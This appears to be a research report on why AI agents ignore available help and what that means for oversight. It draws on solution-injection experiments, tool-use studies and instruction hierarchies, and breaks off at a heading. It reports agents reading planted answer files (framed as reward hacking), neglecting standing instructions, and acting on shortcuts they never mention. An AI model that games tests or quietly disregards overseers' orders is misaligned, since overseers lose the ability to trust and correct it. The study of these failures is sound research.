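# Why trained agents ignore available help, and what that means for oversight

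## Kinds of help and the steps between receiving it and using it

An AI agent is a trained language model that works on a task in steps. It runs a command, calls a tool or sends a message, sees the result, and chooses its next step. Agents write software, book travel and sort email this way. They often don't use the help available to them.

*Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case. An agent had to text the user's roommates and friends who had no account with the payment app Venmo. It asked for a list of the available commands. One was named "solution" and was documented as a command that "returns the complete solution to this task". The agent copied "solution" into its reasoning, between the names of a note-taking app and a bill-splitting app, but then read the manual for the phone app and never ran the command. The agent's model,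 OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b (2025), saw that documentation in more than 97% of its attempts and ran the command in about 0.5%.

What causes this neglect, and does it extend to overseers, meaning the people or systems entitled to instruct, correct or stop an agent? An agent that ignores an available answer wastes effort and sometimes fails at its task. If it ignores a stop order for the same reason, its overseer has lost control of it, even though the agent never decided to disobey.

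### The agent loop

A language model only turns text into more text. The program around it, called the scaffold, runs the model in a loop, supplies its tools and manages the text it receives. Many writers call this program a harness. For example, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, define an agent as a language model plus a harness. Others use "scaffold" for what a developer assembles before the run and "harness" for the machinery that executes it. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) rejects this distinction because the machinery keeps reassembling those parts while the agent works. This report uses "scaffold" for both.

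*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The scaffold combines instructions, tool descriptions and the user's request into one long text and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If it requests a call, the scaffold runs it, appends the output to the text and sends the whole text back. This repeats until the model sends the user an answer or a question. If the user replies, the scaffold appends the reply and the loop starts again.

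A model's context is the text it can see when it chooses its next step. The model bases that choice only on its context and what it learned in training. The scaffold therefore settles a good deal before the model acts, because it "determines what [the model] sees, what it can do", according to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design.

A context also has a maximum length. When a conversation grows too long, Codex compacts it by replacing the full history with something shorter, which in an early version was a summary the model wrote. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the company wants its models to behave, describes a cruder method for ChatGPT, in which the system cuts the conversation and gives priority to keeping the newest and most relevant parts. A user who sees an agent acknowledge an instruction may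 therefore not know, fifty steps later, whether the instruction is still in the model's context.

### How training shapes an agent's habits

Developers first train a model on a vast body of text and then fine-tune it, or train it further, for the work they want it to do. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from example transcripts. *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (2026) describes a research agent fine-tuned on records of expert runs, each a chain of thoughts, actions and observations. Training raised the probability that the model would produce the expert's next thought and action, given everything that came before. The developers had collected the tool outputs in advance and included them in the text, so no tool ran during this training. A model trained this way sees what an expert did after receiving output the expert had asked for. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) notes that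 such imitation leaves agents brittle in situations the examples do not cover.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks itself, and training strengthens whatever behaviour led to reward. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that recent work on planning relies mostly on outcome rewards and synthetic examples. A run that succeeds by using a hint gets the same outcome reward as one that succeeds with more work and never looks for hints. Training therefore pushes the model towards reading hints only if the training tasks include them and they make success more likely.

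Engländer and colleagues build a hypothesis on this. In expert transcripts, the tool output nearly always fits the expert's plan, so the model learns to fetch the information its plan calls for and act on it. It gets no practice at noticing unexpected information, and reinforcement learning then strengthens this habit. The hypothesis would explain the opening example rather well, but so far it is a conjecture.

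### Six channels of help

Help means anything available to the agent that would improve its result. Channels of help differ in when the agent can see the help and who vouches for it.

| Channel | Example | When it reaches the context | Does it come from an overseer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information in the environment | A file that already solves the task | When the agent lists or opens it | Usually not |
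| Tools | A web search | The description at the start, the output after a call | An overseer may grant the tool, but its output has no authority |
| Feedback on an answer | A failed test, or a user's correction | After the agent has answered | Yes for the user's correction, no for the test |
| Answers to questions | Which of two folders the user meant | Only if the agent asks | Yes, if the user answers |
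| Standing instructions | "Ask before you delete anything" | At the start | Yes |
| Messages during the task | "Stop", or "use the other account" | When the scaffold adds them | Yes, if a user or developer sends them |

AI companies have written down whose instructions their models should follow. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, lists three kinds of "principals": Anthropic, the businesses that build on its models, and users. Tool results, documents and search results are not principals, and the model should treat instructions inside them as information. OpenAI ranks its own rules above developers' instructions, and developers' instructions above users'. Under OpenAI's ranking, tool output has no authority unless someone higher up delegates it, as when a user tells the agent to follow the steps on a company wiki.

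An overseer can also be an AI. When one Claude agent directs several others, it has the role that a business or user would have, and what they send back counts only as information.

Guidance is the help an overseer provides: standing instructions, corrections, stop orders, and clarifications of unclear requests. The command in the opening example was not guidance, so the agent had no duty to obey it. A model can reasonably learn to treat a line of documentation differently from a user's order, so evidence about ignored files does not automatically apply to ignored instructions. The two may still be related, because both arrive as text in the same context and the agent has to use that text when choosing its next action.

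### Five steps from help to action

Uptake is the degree to which help changes what the agent does, compared with what the agent would have done without it. Help must pass five steps for any uptake to occur, and it can fail at each.

1. It reaches the context. Failure: an agent deletes old files without querying the backup service, and so never learns that some of them have no copy.
2. The agent notices it. Failure: a file named solution.sh appears in a directory listing, and the agent's reasoning never mentions it.
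3. The agent judges it relevant. Failure: the agent names "solution" among the available apps and opens the phone manual.
4. The agent gives it weight. Failure: a reviewer correctly points out that a total is far too low, and the agent raises it by a sliver.
5. It changes the action. Failure: the agent plans to open the file and never does.

Failures at the start of this chain are easy to overlook because the transcript contains no sign of the missing help. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested for them with 205 simulated phone tasks. Each request left out something important that the agent could have discovered by exploring the phone. For example, a user who asks an agent to delete old documents to free up space does not want it to delete those without a backup. The best of 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, met all the requirements in 48.3% of the tasks. In runs that only partly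 succeeded, agents repeatedly acted on the phone's initial state without checking calendars, connected devices or accessibility settings.

Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept a task only if at least one leading model failed it and at least one passed, and the agents had no way to ask the user anything, so the 48.3% should not be treated as a success rate on everyday requests. The result does establish that capable models often don't look, even when looking would take only one step.

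The later steps are harder to tell apart. Engländer and colleagues had a second model read what the agent wrote each time the solution appeared. It sorted the runs by whether the agent never mentioned the solution, mentioned it without making a plan, refused to use it, or made a plan but did not carry it out. This roughly separates noticing the solution from judging its relevance and acting on it. However, the method relies on written reasoning, and a model may process a line of text without writing about it, so "not noticed" in such results strictly means that the agent did not mention the solution.

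### Neglect, rejection and inability

Three agents could leave the same solution file unopened for different reasons, and a count of opened files would be zero for all of them. The first doesn't notice the file. The second considers it and decides against it, perhaps because it looks like a trap or because opening it seems like cheating. The third would use the file but can't work out how to run it.

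An agent may leave help unused because of neglect, rejection or inability. Neglect means failing to use help without having considered and refused it. Rejection means considering the help and deciding against it, and inability means being unable to use it. These cases need different remedies. An agent that suspects a help file is a trap needs a reason to trust it, but that reason wouldn't help an agent that never noticed the file.

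The rate of use alone isn't enough to determine why an agent left help unused. The agent's written reasoning can reveal that it rejected the help, though in the runs that Engländer and colleagues examined, refusals were rare and none were based on suspicion. To test whether the agent is unable to use the help, an experimenter can order it to do so. When the task description told gpt-oss-120b to find and execute a solution file in a set of command-line tasks, it did so in 95% of runs, so inability explains very little of the low use in those tasks.

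The distinction between refusing an instruction and neglecting it matters even more to an overseer, because a stated refusal at least tells the overseer that the agent won't comply. OpenAI asks its models to be explicit when they cannot carry out an instruction, and in August 2026 it added a section headed "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to its *Model Release Notes*. Askell and colleagues want Claude to comply with a genuine request from Anthropic to stop, and to voice any disagreement rather than ignore the request. Both rules assume that the agent has registered the instruction. An agent that neglects an instruction has nothing to report, so the overseer may learn of the neglect only from the damage it causes.

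### When ignoring help is sensible

An agent is sometimes right not to use help, because some help is wrong. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user sends the agent to a wiki page that an attacker has altered to include steps that switch off two-factor authentication. The agent should question those steps, even though the user told it to follow the page.

Asking for help can also do more harm than good. Every question takes up a user's time, and OpenAI tells its models to avoid trivial ones. It also warns that constant requests for confirmation can train people to approve everything without reading, which would make the overseer's answers worthless when they matter.

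Help can also be redundant. Without a planted solution, gpt-oss-120b completed 40.5% of the everyday app tasks that the opening example comes from. When it would have succeeded anyway, ignoring the answer only made it do some extra work. Ignoring help is troubling when the help is correct and takes little effort to use, the agent could have used it, and the agent fails without it.

### Counting success over several attempts

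Agents behave somewhat randomly, so the same agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next. Researchers therefore run each task several times and report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If an agent makes n attempts at a task and c of them succeed, the estimate for that task is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain only failures. The reported score is the average over all tasks.

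If an agent succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts, its pass@1 is 30%. Of the 45 possible pairs of attempts, 21 contain only failures, so pass@2 is 1 − 21/45, or about 53%. Of the 252 possible groups of five, 21 contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 92%.

A pass@k score that grows slowly with k is a sign that the agent keeps repeating the same approach. An agent that succeeds in half its attempts at every task has a pass@1 of 50%, and so does an agent that always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest. At k = 2 the first agent's score rises to about 78%, while the second agent's score stays at 50% however often it tries.

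Pass@k counts a success the same way whether or not the agent used the available help. Engländer and colleagues therefore also apply its formula to the number of attempts in which the solution appeared in the context and the number in which the agent did anything with it.

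## Agents that see a finished solution and do not open it

Engländer and colleagues wanted to distinguish agents that adapt to what they see from agents that follow a learned routine. They took three benchmarks that came with a reference solution for each task and placed that solution where the agent could find it, a method they call solution injection. The solution had to be complete, so that following it would finish the task, and the agent had to be able to find it through ordinary steps such as listing a folder. They made it obvious on purpose, because an agent that ignores a file labelled as the solution is unlikely to notice subtler clues in a real codebase.

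### The setup

Terminal-Bench tests agents on command-line jobs such as processing files and administering a system. In SWE-Bench Verified, the agent edits a project's code to fix real problems reported on the code-hosting site GitHub. For both, the researchers added a script called solution.sh to the folder where the agent starts. AppWorld, the source of the Venmo example, tests agents on everyday chores in simulated apps. For this benchmark, the researchers added a "solution" command to the help text that lists everything the agent can run.

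The researchers ran each task ten times and computed two new rates with the pass@k formula. Discovery@k is the probability that the solution appears in the agent's context in at least one of k attempts. Interaction@k is the probability that the agent issues a command referring to the solution in at least one of them. At k = 1, these are shares of runs. Interaction is a loose measure of use, since it counts any command that contains the file's name. It would count an agent that deleted solution.sh but might miss one that printed every script in the folder with a wildcard.

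Engländer and colleagues treat interaction as a measure of "environmental curiosity", the capability to recognise and investigate relevant but unexpected observations. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) reserves "curiosity" for agents that predict how their surroundings will respond, improve those predictions as they go, choose actions for what they expect to learn, and retain those improvements once they have left the context. By that standard, an agent that opens solution.sh because its prompt tells it to read every file has not shown curiosity. Engländer and colleagues' experiments measure how often an agent interacts with a useful thing it has seen.

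The main tests used three models: gpt-oss-120b at its highest reasoning setting, the open model GLM-4.7, and Command A Reasoning, a Cohere model that the researchers fine-tuned themselves. They ran these in two scaffolds, Terminus, a minimal one that gives the model a command line, and SWE-agent, which is built for software repair. Unless stated otherwise, the results below come from Terminus with the command line as the only tool.

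### How often agents used what they saw

| Benchmark | Model | Saw the solution | Used it | Used it, given that it was seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | gpt-oss-120b | 81.2% | 37.1% | 46% |
| Terminal-Bench | GLM-4.7 | 78.6% | 49.9% | 63% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command A, fine-tuned on terminal tasks | 79.7% | 50.3% | 63% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | gpt-oss-120b | 98.2% | 17.4% | 18% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | GLM-4.7 | 53.4% | 5.9% | 11% |
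| SWE-Bench Verified | Command A, fine-tuned on terminal tasks | 93.9% | 14.8% | 16% |
| AppWorld | gpt-oss-120b | 97.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| AppWorld | GLM-4.7 | 100.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| AppWorld | Command A, fine-tuned on terminal tasks | 90.8% | 6.3% | 7% |

The last column is interaction@1 divided by discovery@1. It bears on Engländer and colleagues' conclusion that, in most trials, even well-configured agents ignore the solutions they discover. On AppWorld and SWE-Bench, this is true of every model they tested, by a wide margin.

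On Terminal-Bench, most of the models did use the solution file in the majority of runs in which they saw it. GLM-4.7 used it in 63% of those runs, and all the fine-tuned versions of Command A used it in 63–65%. Only gpt-oss-120b, at 46%, and the older GLM-4.5, at 38%, used it in fewer than half. The paper's headline comparison is between discovery in 79–81% of runs and interaction in 37–50%. It is easy to miss that the second range is a share of all runs, including those in which the agent never saw the file.

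GLM-4.7's results ranged from 0.3% to 63%, which doesn't look like a fixed trait of the model. The prompts probably account for some of the spread. On Terminal-Bench, the prompt told agents to investigate every file they found before starting the task. The AppWorld prompt told them to list the available commands, which explains why nearly every run saw the solution, but it didn't ask them to look into each command. The SWE-Bench prompt prescribed a procedure with no step for examining a stray script: read the relevant code, reproduce the error, edit the source, run the reproduction again, and think about edge cases.

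The Terminal-Bench figures partly measure obedience. Although gpt-oss-120b was directly ordered to examine every file, it left the one called "solution" unopened in 54% of the runs in which it had seen it. For an overseer, this is worse than a missed hint because the agent also failed to follow a standing instruction. It is a small piece of evidence that agents can neglect guidance as well as help, although an agent in the middle of a technical job might reasonably not take "every file" literally.

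The planted solutions raised success only where agents used them. For gpt-oss-120b, pass@1 rose from 44.5% to 55.9% on Terminal-Bench, from 40.5% to 43.1% on AppWorld and from 45.9% to 46.9% on SWE-Bench. GLM-4.7 gained 17 points on Terminal-Bench and little or nothing on the other two benchmarks.

### Suspicion, odd names and inability

Perhaps the agents noticed the solution and distrusted it. To sort the runs in which an agent saw the solution and left it alone, the researchers used GLM-4.7, which read the three turns after each sighting. These are its verdicts on gpt-oss-120b:

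| After seeing the solution, the agent ... | Terminal-Bench | SWE-Bench Verified | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| never mentioned it | 50.0% | 96.8% | 78.3% |
| mentioned it but made no plan to use it | 44.6% | 0.8% | 21.0% |
| rejected it as a possible trap | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| rejected it in favour of its own approach | 4.9% | 2.4% | 0.7% |
| planned to use it and never did | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

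GLM-4.7's own runs were similar. None showed suspicion, and even more of them said nothing about the solution. One of the tested models was also the judge, which is not ideal, but the researchers checked 50 of its verdicts by hand and found that the evidence it cited was correct in all of them.

Engländer and colleagues summarize such runs by saying that the agent's reasoning doesn't mention the solution at all. That is true of half the cases for gpt-oss-120b on Terminal-Bench. In most of the others, the agent mentioned the solution and moved on, so it noticed the solution but didn't judge it relevant.

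The solution file's name made almost no difference to how often agents interacted with it. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b interacted with solution.sh in 37.1% of runs and with the same content under the name README.md in 37.5%. On SWE-Bench, in SWE-agent with an editing tool, the agent interacted with a file named SOLUTION_TO_THIS_SPECIFIC_TASK_READ_THIS_FIRST.md in 7.0% of runs, compared with 8.4% for SOLUTION.sh.

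Splitting the solution across two files left the rate at 38%. It dropped to about 20% when the agent had to decrypt the file first, and to about 25% when it had to use a checksum to pick the right file out of 50 near-copies. The agent solved 37.9% of tasks with the encrypted version and 44.5% with no help in the folder, so help that takes work to unlock can apparently reduce the number of tasks an agent solves.

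A setting called temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words. If the agents left the file unopened only because they were stuck on their most probable next step, a higher temperature should have made them open it more often. The researchers tried five temperatures from 0 to 1 and saw no effect.

Inability does not seem to explain the behavior either, since gpt-oss-120b ran the file in 95.00% of its Terminal-Bench runs when directly ordered to, and its success rate rose from 55.9% to 81.7%. A much weaker prompt, a user message sent when the file first appeared that asked whether anything the agent had observed could be relevant to the task, raised interaction with the file from 37.12% to 53.33% and success to 60.0%.

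If 95% of the ordered runs touched the file and 81.7% succeeded, then at least 13 runs in 100 used a supposedly complete solution and still failed. Even measured against that 81.7% success rate, the agent's unprompted use of the file closed only about 31% of the gap, which a later section calls the recovered share.

Two more conditions put the solution's text directly into the context, so the agent had no file to open. Success rose from 44.5% to 61.7% when the text appeared as the agent's own first thought, and to 76.3% when it appeared in the user's task description. The agent had the same help in view from the start both times, yet the gain was nearly twice as large when the help came from the user. An agent that ignores a file may well act on what a person tells it, so anyone arguing from ignored files to ignored overseers has to account for this difference.

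### Reasoning effort, prompts and tools

With more reasoning, gpt-oss-120b used the solution more often on two of the three benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench, it used the solution in 18% of the runs where it saw one at low effort, 37% at medium and 46% at high. On SWE-Bench, the share of all runs in which it used the solution rose from 0.8% to 17.4%. On AppWorld, that share stayed at or near zero at every setting. More reasoning also did little in Sirdeshmukh and Wetter's phone tasks, where the agent had to discover unstated requirements by looking around. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 gained about 1.5 points, and other models gained nothing or got slightly worse.

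The prompt also affected how often agents interacted with the solution. With a basic prompt, gpt-oss-120b interacted with the Terminal-Bench solution in 23% of runs. Telling it to explore the environment first raised the rate to 29%, and telling it to be curious or to reflect after each step added about one percentage point to that. Telling it to investigate every file, which became the default prompt, raised the rate to 37%. Success on the unmodified benchmark also rose, from 40.0% to 44.5%.

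The effect of tools is the odd one. SWE-agent normally offers an editing tool that lets the model view and change files in a structured way, where it would otherwise have to type shell commands. Adding this tool made agents less likely to use a solution they had seen, in all four combinations of model and scaffold:

| Model and scaffold | Command line only | With editing tool |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, Terminus | 18% | 11% |
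| gpt-oss-120b, SWE-agent | 18% | 9% |
| Command A fine-tuned on software repair, Terminus | 23% | 20% |
| Command A fine-tuned on software repair, SWE-agent | 12% | 6% |

Engländer and colleagues write that restricting agents to the command line roughly doubles interaction. That is right for SWE-agent but overstates the increase for Terminus. They conjecture that an agent with a dedicated editor goes straight to editing, while one without it has to read through files to find its way and so comes across more. The timing is consistent with this, because agents that used the solution got to it at about the same point with the editor (median step 18) as without it (median step 15). The editor therefore seems to prevent the detour rather than just delay it. The fine-tuned Command A's task-specific training did not include this editor, which suggests that the habit comes from earlier training.

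The paper also claims that the configurations that maximise curiosity perform best on the unmodified benchmarks. Its results support this for prompts but show the opposite for tools. In SWE-agent, gpt-oss-120b solved 50.8% of the unmodified SWE-Bench tasks with the editor and 5.8% with the command line alone, so removing the editor to make the agent more observant would be a bad trade.

### What training contributes

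To test the effect of training, the researchers fine-tuned Command A on three sets of transcripts: a broad mix of terminal tasks, AppWorld's training tasks, and software repair. For each set, gpt-oss-120b attempted every training task five times, and the researchers kept only the shortest successful run for each task.

The researchers regard AppWorld as covering a small part of what Terminal-Bench covers, since about 5% of Terminal-Bench tasks have the same form. On AppWorld, the narrowly trained model succeeded more often on a single attempt, with a pass@1 of 44.2% against 34.5% for the broadly trained one. But it called the solution command less often (3.7% of runs against 6.3%), and over ten attempts the gap in this interaction widened to 27% against 42%. Its lead in success also disappeared over ten attempts, with a pass@10 of 62.0% against 64.3% on the unmodified benchmark. The researchers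 take this as a sign that narrow training reduces the range of approaches a model tries.

The pass@10 difference is weak evidence because the scores overlap across the three versions of each model, which were trained from different random seeds. The interaction result is stronger on AppWorld, but it doesn't carry over to Terminal-Bench in the way the paper implies. There, the broadly trained model interacted with the solution in 50.3% of runs and the AppWorld-trained model in 40.8%, but this gap comes from how often they found the file rather than from another loss of curiosity. In runs where they had seen the file, both models interacted with it 63% of the time, and the model trained on software repair did so 65% of the time. The AppWorld-trained model found the file less often because it listed folders less. On this benchmark, narrow training affected whether the solution entered the agent's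 context but had no visible effect on what the agent then did with it.

The paper also doesn't establish that narrow fine-tuning "reduces" curiosity, because it gives no interaction rate for Command A before its task-specific training. It compares fine-tuned models with each other, which can't show whether any of them was more curious before fine-tuning.

Engländer and colleagues hypothesize that expert transcripts give a model no practice with surprises. Their data should be an extreme case, because they kept only the shortest successful runs and so discarded runs in which the model stopped to look around. Yet the model they trained on such data for terminal tasks used a solution it had seen 63% of the time, compared with 46% for gpt-oss-120b, which had produced the transcripts. The two started from different base models, so this doesn't refute the hypothesis, but it's not what the hypothesis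 would lead one to expect.

Three attempts to train the missing habit failed to increase interaction with the solution. One selected training runs with curious first turns. Another removed files partway through a run and put them back, to imitate a changing environment. The third inserted adversarial turns that forced the agent to recover, but excluded those turns from what it learned to imitate. If a lack of surprises in the transcripts were the main cause, adding surprises should have helped at least a little. But the paper describes these attempts in a single sentence, so it's hard to say whether they failed because the idea is wrong or because there was too little of this training.

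Other research on training gives mixed evidence. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) examined 100 cases in which an agent in the household simulation ALFWorld reasoned without taking into account what it had just observed. Probes of the model's internal state showed that its mistaken belief shifted only slightly after the new observation, whether the agent was trained with supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. This fits the hypothesis, but the study selected only cases of neglect, so it doesn't show how common they are.

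*Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) suggests that "agents ignore their observations" is the wrong summary. During supervised fine-tuning, models came to rely more on observations and less on the task description. When the researchers swapped the task for another, the models increasingly carried on with actions that no longer suited it. Trained agents may simply do whatever follows naturally from the context so far. A surprising entry in a file listing doesn't interrupt this, and apparently a changed task often doesn't either.

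Another possible cause is the way fine-tuning scores the model. The standard method trains it to reproduce an expert's actions and leaves the environment's output out of the score. Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026) found in *Don't Mask the Environment* that this made small Qwen models worse at predicting terminal output than they had been before training. When the models were also trained to predict the output, their success after fine-tuning hardly changed, but they explored more widely after a round of reinforcement learning. The larger model's pass@16 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 was 27.0%, against 23.6% with the standard method, though its pass@1 was about a point lower. The experiment included no planted solutions, so we don't know whether such a model would open them. The method seems more promising than the three failed recipes because it changes what the model learns from every observation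 instead of adding a few surprising ones.

Rewarding exploration directly also seems to work, at least for the early steps. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) reports that agents trained only on task success don't learn to explore on their own, but rewarding them for covering more of the environment improves both coverage and later task performance. However, coverage is close to discovery, and failure to discover the solution was mostly not the problem in the solution experiments.

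### Would the user want the agent to open it?

Many researchers would call opening a finished solution misconduct, whereas this section has so far treated leaving it unopened as a failure. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, hid answer files in text games and counted every read as reward hacking, which means satisfying a test while defeating its purpose. gpt-oss-120b read the file in 11% of trials, close to the average of 12.7% for the twelve models they tested. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), on rewards for coding agents, likewise lists retrieving a ready-made patch among the hacking behaviours to watch for in training.

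Whether the user wants the agent to use an existing solution depends on the job. Someone who needs a server configured would be glad if the agent found a working script, read it, and used it. Someone who is testing the agent wants it to do the work itself. The prompts in the solution experiments were ambiguous. They told the agent to complete the task "all by yourself without ever asking the user", which is about not bothering people, but a model could read it as a ban on using someone else's solution.

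Training may also explain the low rates. If developers penalise models for copying solutions during training, the models may learn to leave such files alone without writing down why. The judge would classify these runs as "never mentioned it". Models can act on things they don't mention. *Beyond the Task* (Rahman, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 24 household requests in a simulated home and planted shortcuts, such as an arrow on the floor that usually pointed to the room with the requested item. GPT-6.1 Sol went to the right room first 23 percentage points more often when the shortcut worked, but mentioned the pattern in 7% of its runs.

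The closest thing to a replication on newer models partly supports this explanation. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) added a folder called "admin" to the 89 tasks of a revised Terminal-Bench, with the reference solution, the tests and a note describing the contents. File-system monitors logged every access. The researchers ran each model first without a warning, then with a vague warning that the environment might contain an unintended way to solve the task, which the model should avoid. The table shows how many runs included access to the solution.

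| Model | No warning | Vague warning |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 35 of 89 | 16 of 88 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22 of 87 | 6 of 88 |
| Kimi K3 | 20 of 88 | 6 of 85 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 86 | 30 of 87 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15 of 88 | 6 of 86 |

Without a warning, the five models together accessed the solution in 25% of runs, so the newer models also left it alone in most runs. But nobody recorded how often they saw the folder, so this figure can't be compared directly with the 46% and 63% above. A vague one-sentence warning cut accesses by more than half for four of the five models. This is rejection, because the models can recognise a leaked solution as something they shouldn't use and mostly act on that when reminded. How often they do so without a reminder is unknown. Gemini accessed the solution more often when warned, and in one run it convinced itself that the solution script was a legitimate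 part of the task.

In one of its unwarned runs, Claude Opus 5 read a test file that contained the full reference solution, said so in its final report, and offered to redo the work without that file if the user had wanted an independent solution. Using help openly is a decent approach when an agent can't tell whether the help is allowed.

Unstated scruples about cheating may explain some of the original result on the coding benchmarks, but several findings count against a large role. An agent that avoids cheating should open a harmless-looking README.md more readily than solution.sh, but gpt-oss-120b opened both equally often. More reasoning should give an agent more chance to act on scruples, yet it led to more use of the solution. Scruples should also matter more on tasks that look like an exam, but GLM-4.7 used the solution in 63% of the Terminal-Bench runs in which it saw it and in only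 0.3% on AppWorld, where the tasks are household chores and look much less like an exam. The nudge to reflect is weaker evidence than it seems, because it came as a user message and the agent may have taken it as permission.

### Help that nobody would call cheating

A cleaner test uses ordinary information that the agent is clearly supposed to use. *ACCORD* (Jiang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) examined failed runs of GPT-5-mini, 30 from AppWorld and 30 from ALFWorld, with nothing planted in them. In 10 of the AppWorld failures and 20 of the ALFWorld failures, the information needed for the failed action was already in the agent's context, and the agent acted against it. In another 11 AppWorld failures and 8 ALFWorld failures, the agent had never fetched the information. In a typical task, the agent must order the items on an emailed checklist, but the shopping cart already holds three other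 things, and a careless agent orders the whole cart.

They then added a second agent that steps in before every action that changes something. It brings up relevant facts from earlier in the run, looks up missing ones, and blocks the action if it conflicts with them. Together with a prompt to explore first, this raised GPT-5-mini's success on the harder AppWorld tasks from 42.0% to 62.6%. The gain reflects all of these changes, so it doesn't show how much the reminders alone helped. Still, reluctance to cheat can't explain why an agent would ignore the contents of a shopping cart.

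The task a model is given seems to narrow what information it uses. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, gave four models 64 written radiology cases in which a lung nodule appeared next to something life-threatening, such as a collapsed lung under pressure. When asked to report everything significant, the models mentioned the dangerous finding almost every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned the dangerous finding in 8% of cases and Claude Haiku 4.5, the best of the four, in 53%. These were single answers and not agent runs, and leaving something out of a report isn't the same as failing to use it. Still, the models could identify the finding, and they often left it out when given an ordinary, focused request.

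Models from late 2026 show the same narrowing in the household experiment. Rahman and colleagues also planted hazards that grew worse over the 24 requests, such as a puddle spreading towards a power strip. In 60 runs across GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the models gave the owner one warning in total. When they had no task and were shown the same hazard at several moments in order, all four said every time that it was growing. Lowering the reasoning effort made no difference for the two models tested, unlike in the file experiments with gpt-oss-120b.

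Asking the agents to mention any pattern or anything unusual made them report real patterns more often, but it also made them report more patterns that weren't there. The share of runs in which Claude Opus 5.5 stated the shortcut rose from 33% to 80%. In control runs, where the researchers had switched the patterns off, the share in which it claimed to find one rose from 33% to 79%.

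## Tools a model needs and does not call

Unlike a planted solution, which would have helped any agent that followed it, a tool helps only a model that does worse without it. A model that already multiplies three-digit numbers reliably doesn't need a calculator to do so. Before concluding that a model neglects a tool, researchers therefore have to show that this particular model needed it.

Tools also make it easier to study the later steps between help and action. In the experiments below, the tool's description was in the context when the model chose what to do, so if the model didn't call the tool, it wasn't because the help never reached it.

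### Need depends on the model

Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, determine whether a model needs a tool by asking it the same question ten times without any tools. They count the tool as needed for that question unless the model answers correctly all ten times. They then ask the question again with the tool available and record whether the model calls it.

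Four small open models answered 4,000 arithmetic problems with a calculator available, and the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test of factual reliability, with a search tool available. The arithmetic ranged from sums like 21 + 59 to products of three-digit numbers and chains of up to 39 terms. "Mismatch" in the table is the share of questions on which the model missed a needed tool call or made an unneeded one.

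| Questions | Model | Needed, called | Needed, not called | Not needed, called | Not needed, not called | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Qwen3-8B | 438 | 140 | 1,526 | 1,896 | 41.7% |
| Arithmetic | Qwen3-4B | 253 | 581 | 481 | 2,685 | 26.5% |
| Arithmetic | Llama-3.1-8B | 419 | 1,204 | 335 | 2,042 | 38.5% |
| Arithmetic | Llama-3.2-3B | 526 | 1,559 | 600 | 1,315 | 54.0% |
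| TruthfulQA | Qwen3-8B | 69 | 146 | 108 | 494 | 31.1% |
| TruthfulQA | Qwen3-4B | 103 | 153 | 189 | 372 | 41.8% |
| TruthfulQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 98 | 130 | 122 | 467 | 30.8% |
| TruthfulQA | Llama-3.2-3B | 58 | 164 | 104 | 491 | 32.8% |

Llama-3.2-3B called the calculator on 526 of the 2,085 problems where it needed it (25%) and on 600 of the 1,915 problems it could solve reliably without it (31%). It therefore missed about 75% of the calls it needed, and it used the calculator slightly more often when it didn't need it. No other row shows this reversal, but some come close. For example, Qwen3-4B searched on 40% of the TruthfulQA questions where it needed to and on 34% of those where it didn't.

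Qwen3-8B overused the calculator and underused search. It made 1,526 unneeded calculator calls and missed only 24% of the needed ones, but missed 68% of the searches it needed. Qwen3-4B tended to do the opposite, underusing the calculator and overusing search. A general tendency to overuse or underuse tools can't explain this pattern.

The habit can also change with the setup. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B called a tool on 98% of the 250 professional questions that needed none. In the arithmetic experiment, the same model called the calculator on 14% of the problems it could solve without it. The prompts, tools and questions all differed, so neither figure describes the model apart from its setup.

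Cheng and colleagues define need strictly, so a model that is right nine times in ten still "needs" the calculator. The share of arithmetic problems that need the tool also depends on the number of attempts. Averaged across the four models, it was 26% with five attempts per problem and 35% with fifteen.

Needing a tool is also different from benefiting from it. *To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measures the benefit as a model's score when it must use the tool minus its score without it. On a set of word problems with large numbers, Llama-3.2-3B answered 2% correctly when it called a calculator on 97% of them, and 14% correctly when the researchers allowed it calls on only 20%. The model often mishandled the calculator, so some of its "missed" calls would have lowered its score.

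### What a linear probe reads

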